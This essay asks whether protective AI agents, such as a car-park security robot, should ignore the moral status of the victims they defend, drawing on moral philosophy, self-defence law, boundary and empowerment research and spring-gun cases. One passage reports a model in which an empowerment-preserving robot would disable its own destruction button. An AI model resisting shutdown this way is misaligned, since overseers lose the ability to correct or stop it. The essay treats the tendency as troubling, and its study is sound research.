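# Should protective AI agents be blind to the moral status of the entities they defend?

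## What it means for a protector to ignore who is attacked

A protective agent is an AI system with authority to act, possibly with force, to stop harm to a third party. It might be a robot that patrols a car park, or software that locks an intruder out of a hospital's network. Its designers must decide whether it should treat all victims alike. A status-blind agent ignores what kind of thing the victim is and how much it matters morally when deciding whether and how to intervene, whereas a status-sensitive agent lets either factor affect whether it intervenes or how much force it uses.

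Suppose a man in a car park at night swings an iron bar at a child, a dog, a humanoid robot or a parked car. A security robot stands close enough to reach him. It can shout, step in the way, seize his arm or knock him to the concrete, which may fracture his skull. If the man, the bar and the swing are the same in each case, a fully status-blind robot responds the same way whatever the target. Any such response looks wrong in at least one case. Knocking him down would risk fracturing his skull to protect a car, while only shouting would leave the child unprotected.

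The story tells us what the victim is, which makes the appeal of blindness harder to see here. A real robot would have to work that out in a fraction of a second, in bad light, using categories that someone else wrote and that might be flawed. There is no established literature on the question under a single name. The positions come from AI safety proposals, the law and ethics of defensive force, research on how conflicts escalate, and the philosophy of moral status, and most of the writers did not have a security robot in mind.

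### Moral status

A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, whether a little or a great deal (*The Grounds of Moral Status*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Any such being is a moral patient. *Moral Status* (DeGrazia and Millum, 2021) gives three conditions: the being has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations rest on its interests. When the man hits the child, he wrongs the child. A car has no interests, so if he wrecks a working car for no reason, he may well do wrong, but to its owner or others with a claim on it.

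The dog's moral status is more contested. DeGrazia and Millum hold that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Their example is someone secretly beating a wild bird to death. Nobody owns the bird and nobody will ever find out, but the act is still wrong, and they think only the bird's own moral status can explain why. Philosophers who think moral status comes in degrees usually give full status to human beings, such as the child, and a lesser status to most animals. There is a very strong presumption against killing or hurting a being with full status, and it normally holds even when killing that being would save several others.

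The humanoid robot's moral status is unsettled. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic items and found wide agreement that some artificial entities could warrant moral consideration in the future, if not already. Sentience was the most common criterion, but other scholars proposed autonomy, rationality or self-control, and an influential group looked instead to how people treat the entity in social life. A household robot that a family loves might meet the social criterion without being sentient.

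### Kind, capacities and weight

"Ignoring status" can mean ignoring several facts about the victim. One is its kind, such as human, dog, machine or item of property. Another is its capacities, such as whether it can suffer, remember yesterday or make plans. A third is its moral weight, meaning how much its interests count when they conflict with somebody else's. A design can ignore the victim's kind and still depend heavily on its capacities, as the best-known argument against favouring our own species does.

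Peter Singer's *All Animals Are Equal* condemns speciesism by analogy with racism. Singer argues that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it cannot entitle humans to exploit other animals. His argument rests on the principle of equal consideration of interests. According to a student guide from Oxford University Press, this means we should weigh similar interests equally, regardless of race, gender or species, but a being must be able to suffer to have any interests.

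Singer's argument concerns the treatment of animals, but it applies easily to the car park. The dog's pain counts for as much as a similar pain in the child. The car doesn't count, because it cannot suffer, and the humanoid robot counts only if it can. A robot built on Singer's principle would be far from blind, since it would need more information about the victim than a robot with a simple list of protected species. It would have to estimate how badly the blow would hurt. Singer grants that comparisons of suffering across species cannot be precise and replies that precision is not essential. That is a fair reply for someone deciding what to eat, but it is less adequate for a robot that must choose how hard to grip a man's arm.

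DeGrazia and Millum also reject species as a criterion. They argue that every human being is a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate as well as a *Homo sapiens*, and that it is arbitrary to treat just one of these biological kinds as morally important. On their view, comparable interests count equally regardless of species. But a person has many interests that a simple animal lacks, such as those in relationships and long projects, so saving the person's life will ordinarily come first. Persons also have rights that prevent their interests from being traded away for the greater good, which DeGrazia and Millum derive from a person's sense of living out a life story. A protector can therefore put the child ahead of the dog without giving the child extra weight for being human.

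Unequal treatment is therefore poor evidence of unequal status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status points out that if death takes much more from an adult human than from a rabbit, there is a stronger reason to save the human, even if the two have the same status. A robot that went to the child's aid faster than the dog's might be responding to how much each stood to lose.

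Strict blindness is harder to specify than it sounds because the size of a harm depends partly on the victim's capacities. A broken leg is worse than a bent axle largely because somebody feels the break. A robot told to respond only to the size of the harm would therefore still take the victim's capacities into account if "harm" included suffering or a lost future. To be strictly blind, it would have to go by physical facts alone, such as the force of the blow or the depth of the dent.

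### When to act and how hard

The phrase "defend the victim" covers two decisions. The trigger is the condition that makes the agent intervene, and the force ceiling is the greatest harm the agent may do to an attacker in a given case. In *When Should We Protect AI*, Mikeda (2026) makes a similar distinction in a framework for organisations that build possibly conscious systems. Thresholds determine when an organisation must act, and a continuous scale determines how much weight it gives to the system's welfare. The framework concerns how developers should treat their own machines, not defence against attackers, but the distinction also applies here.

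An agent can ignore moral status when deciding whether to act but consider it when deciding how much force to use, or the reverse. With a blind trigger and a status-sensitive ceiling, the security robot acts whenever the man swings the bar at anything, but it may knock him down only to protect the child. With the reverse arrangement, it does nothing while he wrecks the car, but once he attacks a protected victim, it may use the same maximum force whether that victim is a child or a dog. Some AI safety writers treat the breach of an agent's boundary, the interface between its inside and its surroundings, as harm, and this idea could help define a blind trigger.

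Mikeda also distinguishes two ways protection can be graded. In the weight-based version, all moral patients get the same types of protection, but these carry more or less weight depending on the patient's status. In the content-based version, the types of protection themselves differ with status. Applied to the force ceiling, a weight-based rule would allow every kind of force to defend the dog, but would require a graver threat to the dog before allowing the rougher kinds. A content-based rule might let the protector shout or put up a barrier to defend the dog, but never strike the attacker.

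Law and ethics already limit defensive force. Necessity requires that no less harmful means would stop the attack, so if seizing the man's arm would stop him, the robot may not knock him down. Imminence requires that the attack be under way or about to begin, so the robot may not use force against a man who is merely carrying a bar. Proportionality requires that the defensive harm not be excessive relative to the harm it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a woman who is about to be slapped for spilling tomato juice and can prevent the slap only by killing her attacker with a flamethrower. Killing the attacker would meet the necessity condition but would still be plainly wrong.

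The robot can apply necessity and imminence while knowing little about the victim, because they depend mostly on the bar, the man's arm, the time left and the means available. To judge proportionality, it also needs some value for what is under attack. The self-defence entry distinguishes two things that the victim of an unjust attack suffers: the harm, which depends on the victim's wellbeing, and the wrong, which depends on the victim's moral status. The car can suffer neither, though its owner can, and the law ranks persons above property. A robot that ignores these differences risks a proportionality error, meaning that it uses too much or too little force for what is actually under attack.

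### The man with the bar

A robot that ignores the victim's moral status can still consider the attacker's carefully, and it has good reason to, since injuring the attacker is the main harm of intervening. If it ignored the attacker's status too, it would use the same force on a man, a biting dog and a runaway delivery cart, and so would fail to wreck the cart even though that is an easy choice.

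The man has full moral status whatever he is swinging at, so we need to explain why the robot may hurt him. The usual explanation is liability, which means that in the circumstances an attacker lacks the right against harm that he would otherwise have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's self-defence entry makes proportionality depend on the "moral status" of the person who bears the force, and "moral status" there refers to liability. In its example, a defender throws a grenade that will injure both his attacker and an innocent bystander. Even if their injuries are equal, the bystander's is far harder to justify.

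Philosophers disagree about what makes an attacker liable to defensive force. One account requires him to be blameworthy, and another requires only that he be morally responsible for the threat. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it enough that he will violate the victim's rights unless someone stops him. If the man in the car park is acting under a delusion, he keeps his rights under the first two accounts, but Thomson's permits force against him. A robot with no information about the victim may therefore still have to distinguish a vandal from a man who is ill.

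The victim's moral status also affects whether the attacker is liable. The accounts just described assume that an attacker is liable only if he threatens to violate someone's rights. If animals have no rights, a man who beats a stray dog is not liable on these accounts, and the robot needs some other justification for hurting him. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich challenged this assumption in 2025. They argue that liability requires only that the attacker act impermissibly, all things considered, so harming an animal might make him liable even if animals have no rights. A designer who accepted their proposal would not have to decide whether dogs have rights, but would still have to decide whether hitting a particular victim is wrong, and the answer is different for a dog than for a shopping trolley.

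### Asimov's First Law and Neely's objection

The most famous rule for a protective machine is the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to "allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence, each subject to the laws above it. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov drew up the three laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940, and all three appeared in Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround".

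The First Law's trigger depends on the victim's kind. A robot under it must protect the child, but it need not help the dog, the car or the other robot unless a human orders it to. Among humans, however, the law is meant to be blind. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), which analyses the stories as thought experiments in design, quotes a passage in which a robot may not harm a human, "variety skunk or variety angel". That includes the man with the bar, so the robot must save the child without injuring him. Asimov's robots handle such conflicts by weighing harms. In the first story, a robot judges that knocking the breath out of a girl is a lesser injury than letting a tractor hit her, so it snatches her from the tractor's path.

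The First Law therefore depends on how "human" is defined. Clarke notes that designers could define a human by skin colour, height or accent, and that one of Asimov's own characters recognises that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". In the later novels, the people of the planet Solaria build robots that recognise people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent, and these robots can harm anyone else without breaking the First Law. In a 1974 story, two robots conclude that they are the superior kind of human. These examples are fictional and don't show how often a real system would fail in this way, but any rule that protects a class is only as good as the definition of that class, and somebody controls the definition. A status-blind trigger has no such definition to corrupt, although it still needs a definition of "attack".

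In her part of Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosopher Erica Neely objects that a ban on ever harming a human is unethical in the case of a true AI, because it would deny that AI a right to self-defence. If the humanoid robot in the car park is a true AI, under the First Law it could dodge or block the bar but not hurt the man to save itself. Clarke had already concluded from the text that a robot could defend itself against humans only if it were quick and dexterous enough to avoid injuring them.

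Neely's objection concerns force that a victim uses to defend itself. Extending it to a third party that defends the victim is a further step, but a natural one, since philosophers generally discuss self-defence and the defence of others together. Neely places machines on a spectrum, from toasters and microwaves, which have no interests, to true AIs, which have interests and the rationality to judge moral situations. In 2019 she put existing machines somewhere in the middle. Her view does not support blindness to moral status, because a protector that followed it would defend some robots but not others and would have to tell them apart.

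## The case for defending any boundary, whoever it belongs to

A protector could do without a protected class, such as the First Law's human beings, if it could recognise harm from the structure of an event alone. Harm would occur when something outside an agent gets past the agent's control of its own insides, or when an agent loses its power to act. Two lines of research have formalised these ideas mathematically. The researchers wanted to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, or to find a workable substitute for Asimov's laws. They did not set out to decide whether a guard should treat a child and a dog alike, which is the question the car park cases below use their work to examine.

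### Boundaries before preferences

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (July 2022), the first in a series of posts, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that game theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of a boundary. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space, or of an abstract space such as cyberspace, and does not count arbitrary constraints or social norms. His examples, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border.

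Many plans for safe AI ask the system to work out what people want and then act on it. Critch wants to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) gives the example of a bacterium, whose boundary anyone can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what it prefers. Judging harm by boundaries would also be convenient for a security robot. It cannot ask a dog what it wants, and a humanoid robot may have no wants, but a camera can often show whether the bar broke the surface.

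Critch (2022) suggests a deeper reason in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which is that parties with very different values are more likely to accept a norm if they can state it in terms that all of them can check, such as causation and information. He labels this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find. He also holds that the principles for respecting boundaries are "not unique to humans" and simple enough to carry over between species and between scales of organisation.

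The best argument for a blind trigger, which responds only to the breach, is probably that it does not require people to agree on how much each victim matters. The dog's owner, the robot's manufacturer and a passer-by who thinks machines are mere tools may never agree on that, but they have a much better chance of agreeing on whether the man broke through something's skin or casing.

Critch's definition does leave some victims out, however. He defines a living system as a part of the world that has a boundary between its interior and everything else, with channels running in and out, and that makes decisions that maintain this arrangement. The child and the dog qualify, but the parked car does not, because it does nothing to preserve itself. A bacterium qualifies, and a humanoid robot that recharges its own battery and steps out of the way of traffic might too. Whether a victim is covered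 therefore depends on how it is organised, which matches no ordinary view of who matters.

### Measuring a breach

The formal version of a boundary is a Markov blanket, a layer that screens a system's inside from its outside. If you know the state of the layer and the inside, knowing the state of the outside as well doesn't help you predict what the inside will do next. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives the example of light, which activates your eyes and affects your brain only through the signals they send.

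Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. The environment is E and the system's inside, which he calls the viscera, is V. The boundary has a passive part, P, which the environment mostly controls and which we can think of as perceptions, and an active part, A, which the inside mostly controls and which we can think of as actions. If the separation is perfect, V, A and P together settle everything that can be known about the system's next inner state and next action. Any extra influence from the environment is infiltration:

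Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P), aggregated over time

The prime marks the next moment. The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula measures how much looking at the environment would improve your prediction of the system's next inner state and action if you already knew its present inner state, actions and perceptions. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures the information that leaks out other than through actions, as it would if someone could read your mind.

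Suppose the man in the car park is as likely to shout at the dog as to stay silent. His shout reaches the dog's ears at one moment and frightens it at the next. If you know what its ears registered, you can predict the fear without knowing anything about the man, so infiltration is 0 bits. Now suppose he is as likely to strike the dog as not, a blow always breaks its leg, and nothing the dog sees or hears predicts the blow. Before you look at the man, the leg has an even chance of breaking, which is one bit of uncertainty. Looking at him removes that uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 bit. If his blows break the leg only half the time, infiltration falls to about 0.31 bits.

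The numbers stay the same if the child or the humanoid robot takes the dog's place. They also stay the same if the blow kills instead of breaking a leg, because death in this example is also a single yes-or-no fact. A more detailed description of the victim would give different numbers, but they would still measure how far the outside determines the inside, not how bad that is for anybody. Infiltration could therefore trigger a defense, but it cannot set a limit on force without some further measure of harm.

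The measure also depends on the probabilities that go into it. If the man were certain to strike at every moment, looking at him would remove no uncertainty, so infiltration would be 0 bits even though he was beating the dog. In a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) gives a definition that should avoid this problem. He says you pierce a boundary if your action makes an abstract model of that boundary predict worse than it otherwise would have. A model of an ordinary dog predicts an uninjured leg, so routine beatings should produce prediction errors.

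Comparing an action with what would otherwise have happened creates its own difficulty, as davidad points out. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside would probably be a breach, because people can normally walk out into the street. If the person were already a prisoner, more concrete would add no new error and so would not count as a breach.

### The night watchman

In August 2022 davidad proposed a night-watchman AI that would defend boundaries on a global scale. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) collects his statements about it. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. The AI would be a "singleton", a single power that no rival could overrule, and would ensure a baseline of security for its citizens, "which may include humans & AIs". People could then have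 their own AIs, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. In 2023 he added that such a watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors".

He also proposed an objective. Give each citizen a boundary score, b, which is zero if nobody has violated their boundary and negative to the extent that somebody has. Give each citizen a resource score, r, which is zero if they have baseline access to natural resources and negative to the extent that they fall short. The watchman's utility is the minimum over all citizens. On one simple reading, this means the single worst score that anyone has:

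U = the lowest b or r of any citizen

Suppose death scores −10 and a badly dented casing −4. If the man is about to kill the child and another man is about to badly dent the humanoid robot, U will be −10 unless the watchman saves the child. The watchman must therefore save her, because she faces the worse breach. The formula does not take into account that she is human. If the other man were about to destroy the robot completely, and this also scored −10, the formula would not favour the child.

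The same arithmetic limits force. Fracturing a man's skull to prevent a dented casing would lower U from −4 to −8, so the watchman may not do it. Breaking his arm to save the child's life would raise U from −10 to −5, so it should. This is a kind of proportionality rule that follows from counting the aggressor as a citizen like any other, but it ignores the aggressor's liability. If the watchman can save the child only by killing the man who is trying to murder her, U is −10 whether or not it acts, so it has no reason to act under the formula. Ordinary self-defence law and most moral philosophers would permit the killing.

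A minimum can also stay the same while more citizens are harmed. If one citizen has already suffered a breach of −10 that nobody can repair, U stays at −10 whether or not another citizen's arm is broken, so the watchman has no reason to prevent the injury. The usual fix, which would be easy to add, is to compare the next-worst-off citizens whenever the worst-off are tied. Assigning the scores is harder. To put a fractured skull and a dented casing on one scale, someone must decide how bad each of them is, and the number of bits that crossed the boundary doesn't determine that.

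The proposal belongs to a larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in which a very capable AI stays confined and people take from it only plans for limited tasks that provably meet certain safety criteria. The plan relies on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that there is a set of features of how events unfold, each understandable to humans, that can feasibly be kept near zero with technology that science can reach, and that keeping them all there would make humanity very likely to survive. Boundary violations are his leading candidates for such features.

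If the hypothesis is true, a protector can keep humanity safe without a theory of the good life or a ranking of who matters most, but it would leave a great deal undone. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes a 2023 explanation of the plan, which says the approach could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. A tumour grows inside the person's Markov blanket, so treating it would mean crossing the boundary the AI is meant to preserve.

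A few prohibitions may not be enough. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI could follow a respectable set of moral rules and still be dangerous, and that standard versions of deontology, the family of theories built on duties and prohibitions, need not make it especially safe. The argument is about moral theories rather than boundaries, and part of it doesn't apply to the hypothesis, because davidad would choose prohibitions for the safety they produce, not their moral appeal. But someone still has to show that they produce it. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes an AI that runs the whole economy until people can no longer support themselves, and then stops. Everybody dies, even though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. A rule against breaches alone would not catch this case, but the resource score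 in davidad's objective would.

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, independently arrived at a similar idea. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), he proposes that a leading power or coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping world peace. It would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a rival ASI that could defeat it. It would also block some nonviolent acts, such as extortion in negotiations and premature claims to outer space. States would still handle one-off murders, so the watchman would leave protecting the child in the car park to the police.

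Neyman's watchman avoids most of the difficulty about proportionality because it is so powerful. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail and, if the warning did not work, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. A protector that can always disarm an attacker harmlessly loses little by ignoring who the victim is, since it never has to decide whether a victim is worth an injury. A security robot that can stop a man only by throwing him onto concrete does have to decide this. Neyman also accepts, with regret, that China might join only if the agreement made an exception for Taiwan. Concessions like this could leave even a watchman with a simple job protecting some populations and not others.

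### Preserving the power to act

The other line of research measures what a victim can still do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from the problem that robots cannot reliably interpret words such as "harm", over which even human lawyers argue. They propose to replace the words with a quantity called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its own sensors register later, or in other words the most information the agent could send to its future self by acting on the world:

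Empowerment in state r = max I(S′ ; A | r)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is its next sensor reading, and the maximum is over all the ways it could choose its actions. The calculation can also cover several steps. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose a person is on an open grid and can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. She can reach five squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With walls on two sides she can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. She has 0 bits if someone locks her into a single square or kills her.

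A robot that acts to keep its partner's empowerment high will behave protectively in many situations. In one simulation by Salge and Polani, a laser stops a person from passing but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, and it drops when the robot stands so close that it gets in the person's way. Salge and Polani also describe a computer game in which an artificial companion and a player on a grid face two enemies. The companion escapes its own death, shoots the enemy that threatens the player, and then deals with the other one. It chose each move to increase a weighted sum of empowerment measures, looking two steps ahead, and had no rule about rescue.

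The formula doesn't refer to humans, so a robot could compute the same quantity for a dog or another robot. The parked car scores zero because it has no actions to choose. But Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot must first identify the human in its surroundings and know what that human can perceive and do. The software that picks out whose empowerment to protect therefore still needs the concept of a human that the formula omits.

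The game shows why that choice matters. The companion kills two enemies without hesitation because their empowerment is not in its sum. A security robot that maximised only the child's empowerment would be just as ready to kill the man with the bar, even to prevent a small injury to the child. This objective would not count the aggressor at all, while davidad's counts him in full. Neither matches the ordinary view that an attacker loses some, but not all, of his protection.

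Empowerment also misses harms that do not reduce anybody's options. A beating that hurts the dog badly but leaves it able to move as before does not reduce its empowerment. If the first blow knocks a child unconscious, she can do nothing for the next few seconds, so if the robot looks only that far ahead, the second blow does not reduce her empowerment any further. A longer time horizon would help, but the computation then grows quickly, and Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation. As they present it, the principle suits immediate dangers such as a bullet or a pit.

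Later researchers have tried to get closer to what people mean by power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could attain. For each goal, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it, given human error and how others are likely to behave. They square the probabilities, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses has four outcomes, each attainable with probability one half, and so has 0 bits. The measure therefore rewards a robot for making people's choices dependable.

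They tested the idea in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a person and a goal the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This proof of concept shows that a robot can be useful without knowing what somebody wants, but it involved one person and no attacker, so it does not show how such a robot would behave in a fight.

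When several people are present, the robot needs a way to combine measures of their power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant serving only one person can reduce another's power. The researchers generated many grid worlds containing an assistant, a user and a bystander. In 27 to 96 per cent of these worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, the assistant reduced the bystander's power while helping the user. A bodyguard robot could do the same to everyone near its client, which is a good reason for a protector to take everyone present into account.

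*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adopts an explicit axiom of anonymity, under which the total measure of human power may depend on how power is distributed among people but not on which person has it. The paper also gives extra protection to those with the least power. An adjustable parameter, ξ, sets how strongly the robot resists inequality. The robot may not take away one person's last choice between two options to benefit k others who each have one such choice, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This protects the person against any gain to one other when ξ is 1, and against any gains to seven others when ξ is 3.

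A guard built on this objective would have a troubling tendency to preserve itself, because its destruction would permanently take power away from people who depend on it. Heitzig and Potham find that in most versions of a simple model, the robot would disable a button that destroys it but would usually leave a pause button working. This tendency would need close watching in a machine with authority to use force.

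### Whose boundaries?

These proposals are all impartial within a group, but somebody else has to decide who is in the group. In davidad's objective, the group is the citizens. Heitzig and Potham sum over humans, and they expect that identifying "who counts as human" will become a problem in very large settings. The First Law also protects humans without defining who counts as one.

*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) records a February 2024 exchange between davidad and the researcher who compiled his statements. The researcher suggested that by "boundaries" davidad meant those around moral patients, "namely humans", and to some degree those around animals and plants, and maybe nations and institutions. Davidad agreed "to first order" and wrote that his ultimate goal was to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and excluding humans from cooperation. A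 year earlier he had spoken of defending the boundaries of "existing sentient beings", and in 2022 of citizens who might include AIs. These three groups differ. A dog would belong to the second and only partly to the first, while an AI that feels nothing could belong only to the third.

He therefore uses boundaries to define what counts as harming a moral patient, not to avoid asking who the moral patients are. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* takes the same approach. It defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket and suggests that an AI might search for the blankets of the moral patients "that we want the AI system to respect".

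Some selection of this kind looks unavoidable, because boundaries are everywhere. Each of the child's trillions of cells has a membrane, and so does each bacterium in an infected cut on her knee. A guard that defended every boundary equally would have to protect the bacteria from her antibiotics. It would also have to stop a surgeon from operating on her, unless it could take account of consent. A designer could limit the guard to large, self-preserving systems without mentioning humans, which would come closer to real blindness than anything davidad or Critch has proposed. But the designer would presumably choose the limit to include children and exclude bacteria, and that choice would rely on a view about moral status.

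### Harm without a breach

A person can also suffer harm while their boundary stays intact. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve, whose boundary an AI protects from any breach. Bob knew Steve before the AI existed, so he knows what Steve cares about. He creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, without ever telling Steve. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary, and nothing that Steve does or experiences changes. If things can go badly for Steve without his knowledge, Bob has hurt him.

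In an everyday version of the case, the man in the car park beats the child's dog to death while she is away, and she never finds out. A guard that defends only human boundaries has no reason to step in, but one that defends every self-preserving system does, because the man breaches the dog's own boundary. It would protect the minds that Bob creates for the same reason. The objection therefore counts most heavily against the partly blind position that davidad holds. A fully blind guard would prevent the harm to Steve and to the child as a side effect, without recognising either of them as a victim.

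The commenter also argues that even if designers patched this gap and every other gap humans can find, a clever enough AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find one they had missed. The commenter concludes that it would be better to ensure that no such AI comes to want to hurt him, but grants that boundaries may still be useful against lesser threats. Since a man with an iron bar is a lesser threat, the argument only slightly weakens the case for a security robot. It is a much stronger objection to a watchman that has to restrain other superintelligent systems.

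Another commenter on the same post expects any definition of a boundary to fail in one of two ways. If it is narrow, people will have easy ways to torture or destroy someone without breaching it. If it is broad enough to cover everything about a person, other people will breach it all the time in ordinary life, and the protector will need a theory of implied consent to tell which breaches matter. Nobody has proved this for all possible definitions, as someone replied. But it describes the difficulty well, and davidad's answers to a list of test cases put his definition on the narrow side. He says that destroying all of someone's food without touching them is almost surely not a breach, and that withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not one. He says ordinary speech isn't a breach either, but manipulative advertising might be, which he calls a weak point of the concept.

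His remedy for the food case is to add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and breathable air. The resource score in his objective has the same purpose. But it is much harder to be blind about resources than about breaches, because the protector can't tell whether an entity has fallen below its baseline without knowing what kind of thing it is. A child needs food and water, a dog needs different food, and a humanoid robot needs electricity and spare parts.

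## The case for matching force to what is under attack

Machines that defend a boundary without regard to whose it is are much older than AI. A spring gun is a gun rigged to fire when somebody opens a door or steps on a wire. Any breach sets it off, and it has only one level of force. English and American courts dealt with spring guns for a century and a half, and most of their conclusions support the view that a protector must know what it is defending, because the value of that thing limits how badly it may hurt an attacker.

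### Spring guns

In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), an English court refused to compensate a trespasser who had stepped on the wire of a spring gun in a wood where he knew the landowner had set such guns. One judge reasoned that a trespasser who knew this had in effect fired the gun himself. Yet the court admitted that an owner who met a trespasser face to face could not shoot him just because he had ignored a warning. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, saw no good reason to treat the two cases differently. They argued that a trespasser who hopes to avoid the wire takes a risk but does not agree to be injured.

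The decision caused such a protest that Parliament overturned it in 1827. The new statute made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, except to protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. The exception makes sense if it matters what the gun is protecting, since a house at night usually has people asleep in it. But the exception depended on the building and the hour, which are only a rough guide to whether anyone is at home.

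An owner who is present can warn an intruder, work out what he wants and use no more force than the situation calls for. Bohlen and Burns pointed out that a mechanical device can do none of this. In one Virginia case, a shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman who was trying the shop door. Bohlen and Burns also held that no interest in property alone can equal the interest that a person and society have in life and limb. On that view, it is wrong to maim a petty thief even if the device has caught the right person.

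Courts allowed barbed wire even though it injures thieves and lost children alike. Bohlen and Burns explained that the injuries are slight, that people expect such fences, and that owners often have no other practical way to guard their land. The law therefore tolerated indiscriminate protection as long as it could do little harm. By the same reasoning, a security robot could defend the child, the dog and the car in the same way if it only ever shouted and stood in the way, but it would then fail to protect the child whenever that was not enough.

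In the best-known American case, Edward and Bertha Briney set a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse in June 1967, after ten years of break-ins there. They tied the gun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to stealing goods worth less than $20 and paid a $50 fine. He also sued, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

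In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award on the principle that a landowner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. One judge dissented, arguing that owners who had not intended to kill or seriously injure anyone should be liable only for negligence. Lowering the gun was a crude attempt to set a force ceiling, but a shotgun blast to the legs was still far too much force to protect some jars.

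### The boy at the garage door

Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. He kept about $2,500 worth of property in the garage and sometimes slept there. In March 1970 somebody stole tools from his home, and on 12 May he found a bent lock and pry marks on the garage doors. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed it at the centre of the doors and wired it to one of them so it would fire if the door opened several inches.

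On the afternoon of 15 May two boys, aged 16 and 15, came to the house while Ceballos was out. Neither had a gun or a knife. They looked through the windows and saw nobody. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. He later testified that he had wanted musical equipment to sell so he could pay a debt, though he was not sure he would have gone through with it. Ceballos told the police he "didn't have much and he wanted to protect what he did have". A jury convicted him of assault with a deadly weapon, and he received probation.

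Ceballos argued on appeal that he could lawfully have shot a burglar in person, and so could do it with a device. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected this argument, partly because trap guns endanger children, firefighters and police officers, and are "without mercy or discretion". The court also refused to let criminal guilt depend on who happened to open the door.

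The court's other reason was that little was at stake. California's statute appeared to allow killing to prevent any felony, but the court limited this to "forcible and atrocious" crimes such as murder and robbery, which put people in danger. The break-in endangered nobody, because only the two boys were there. Ceballos had cited an earlier case in which a café owner hid inside his café and lawfully shot a burglar without warning, but the court replied that nobody had been on Ceballos's premises for the boys to threaten.

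If Ceballos had been asleep in the garage that afternoon, a break-in by the same boy with the same crowbar might have threatened a life, and the legal argument would have been much harder. The pistol could not have detected the difference. A robot designed to ignore whether it was guarding a sleeping man or musical equipment would have the same defect, even if its sensors could tell them apart.

### Separate rules for people and property

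The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for criminal law, which many American states have drawn on, has separate sections for defending oneself (§ 3.04), other people (§ 3.05) and property (§ 3.06). In self-defence, a person may use deadly force only against death, serious bodily injury, kidnapping or rape. To defend someone else, a person may generally use the force they could use against the same injury to themselves, provided they believe the other person would also be entitled to use it.

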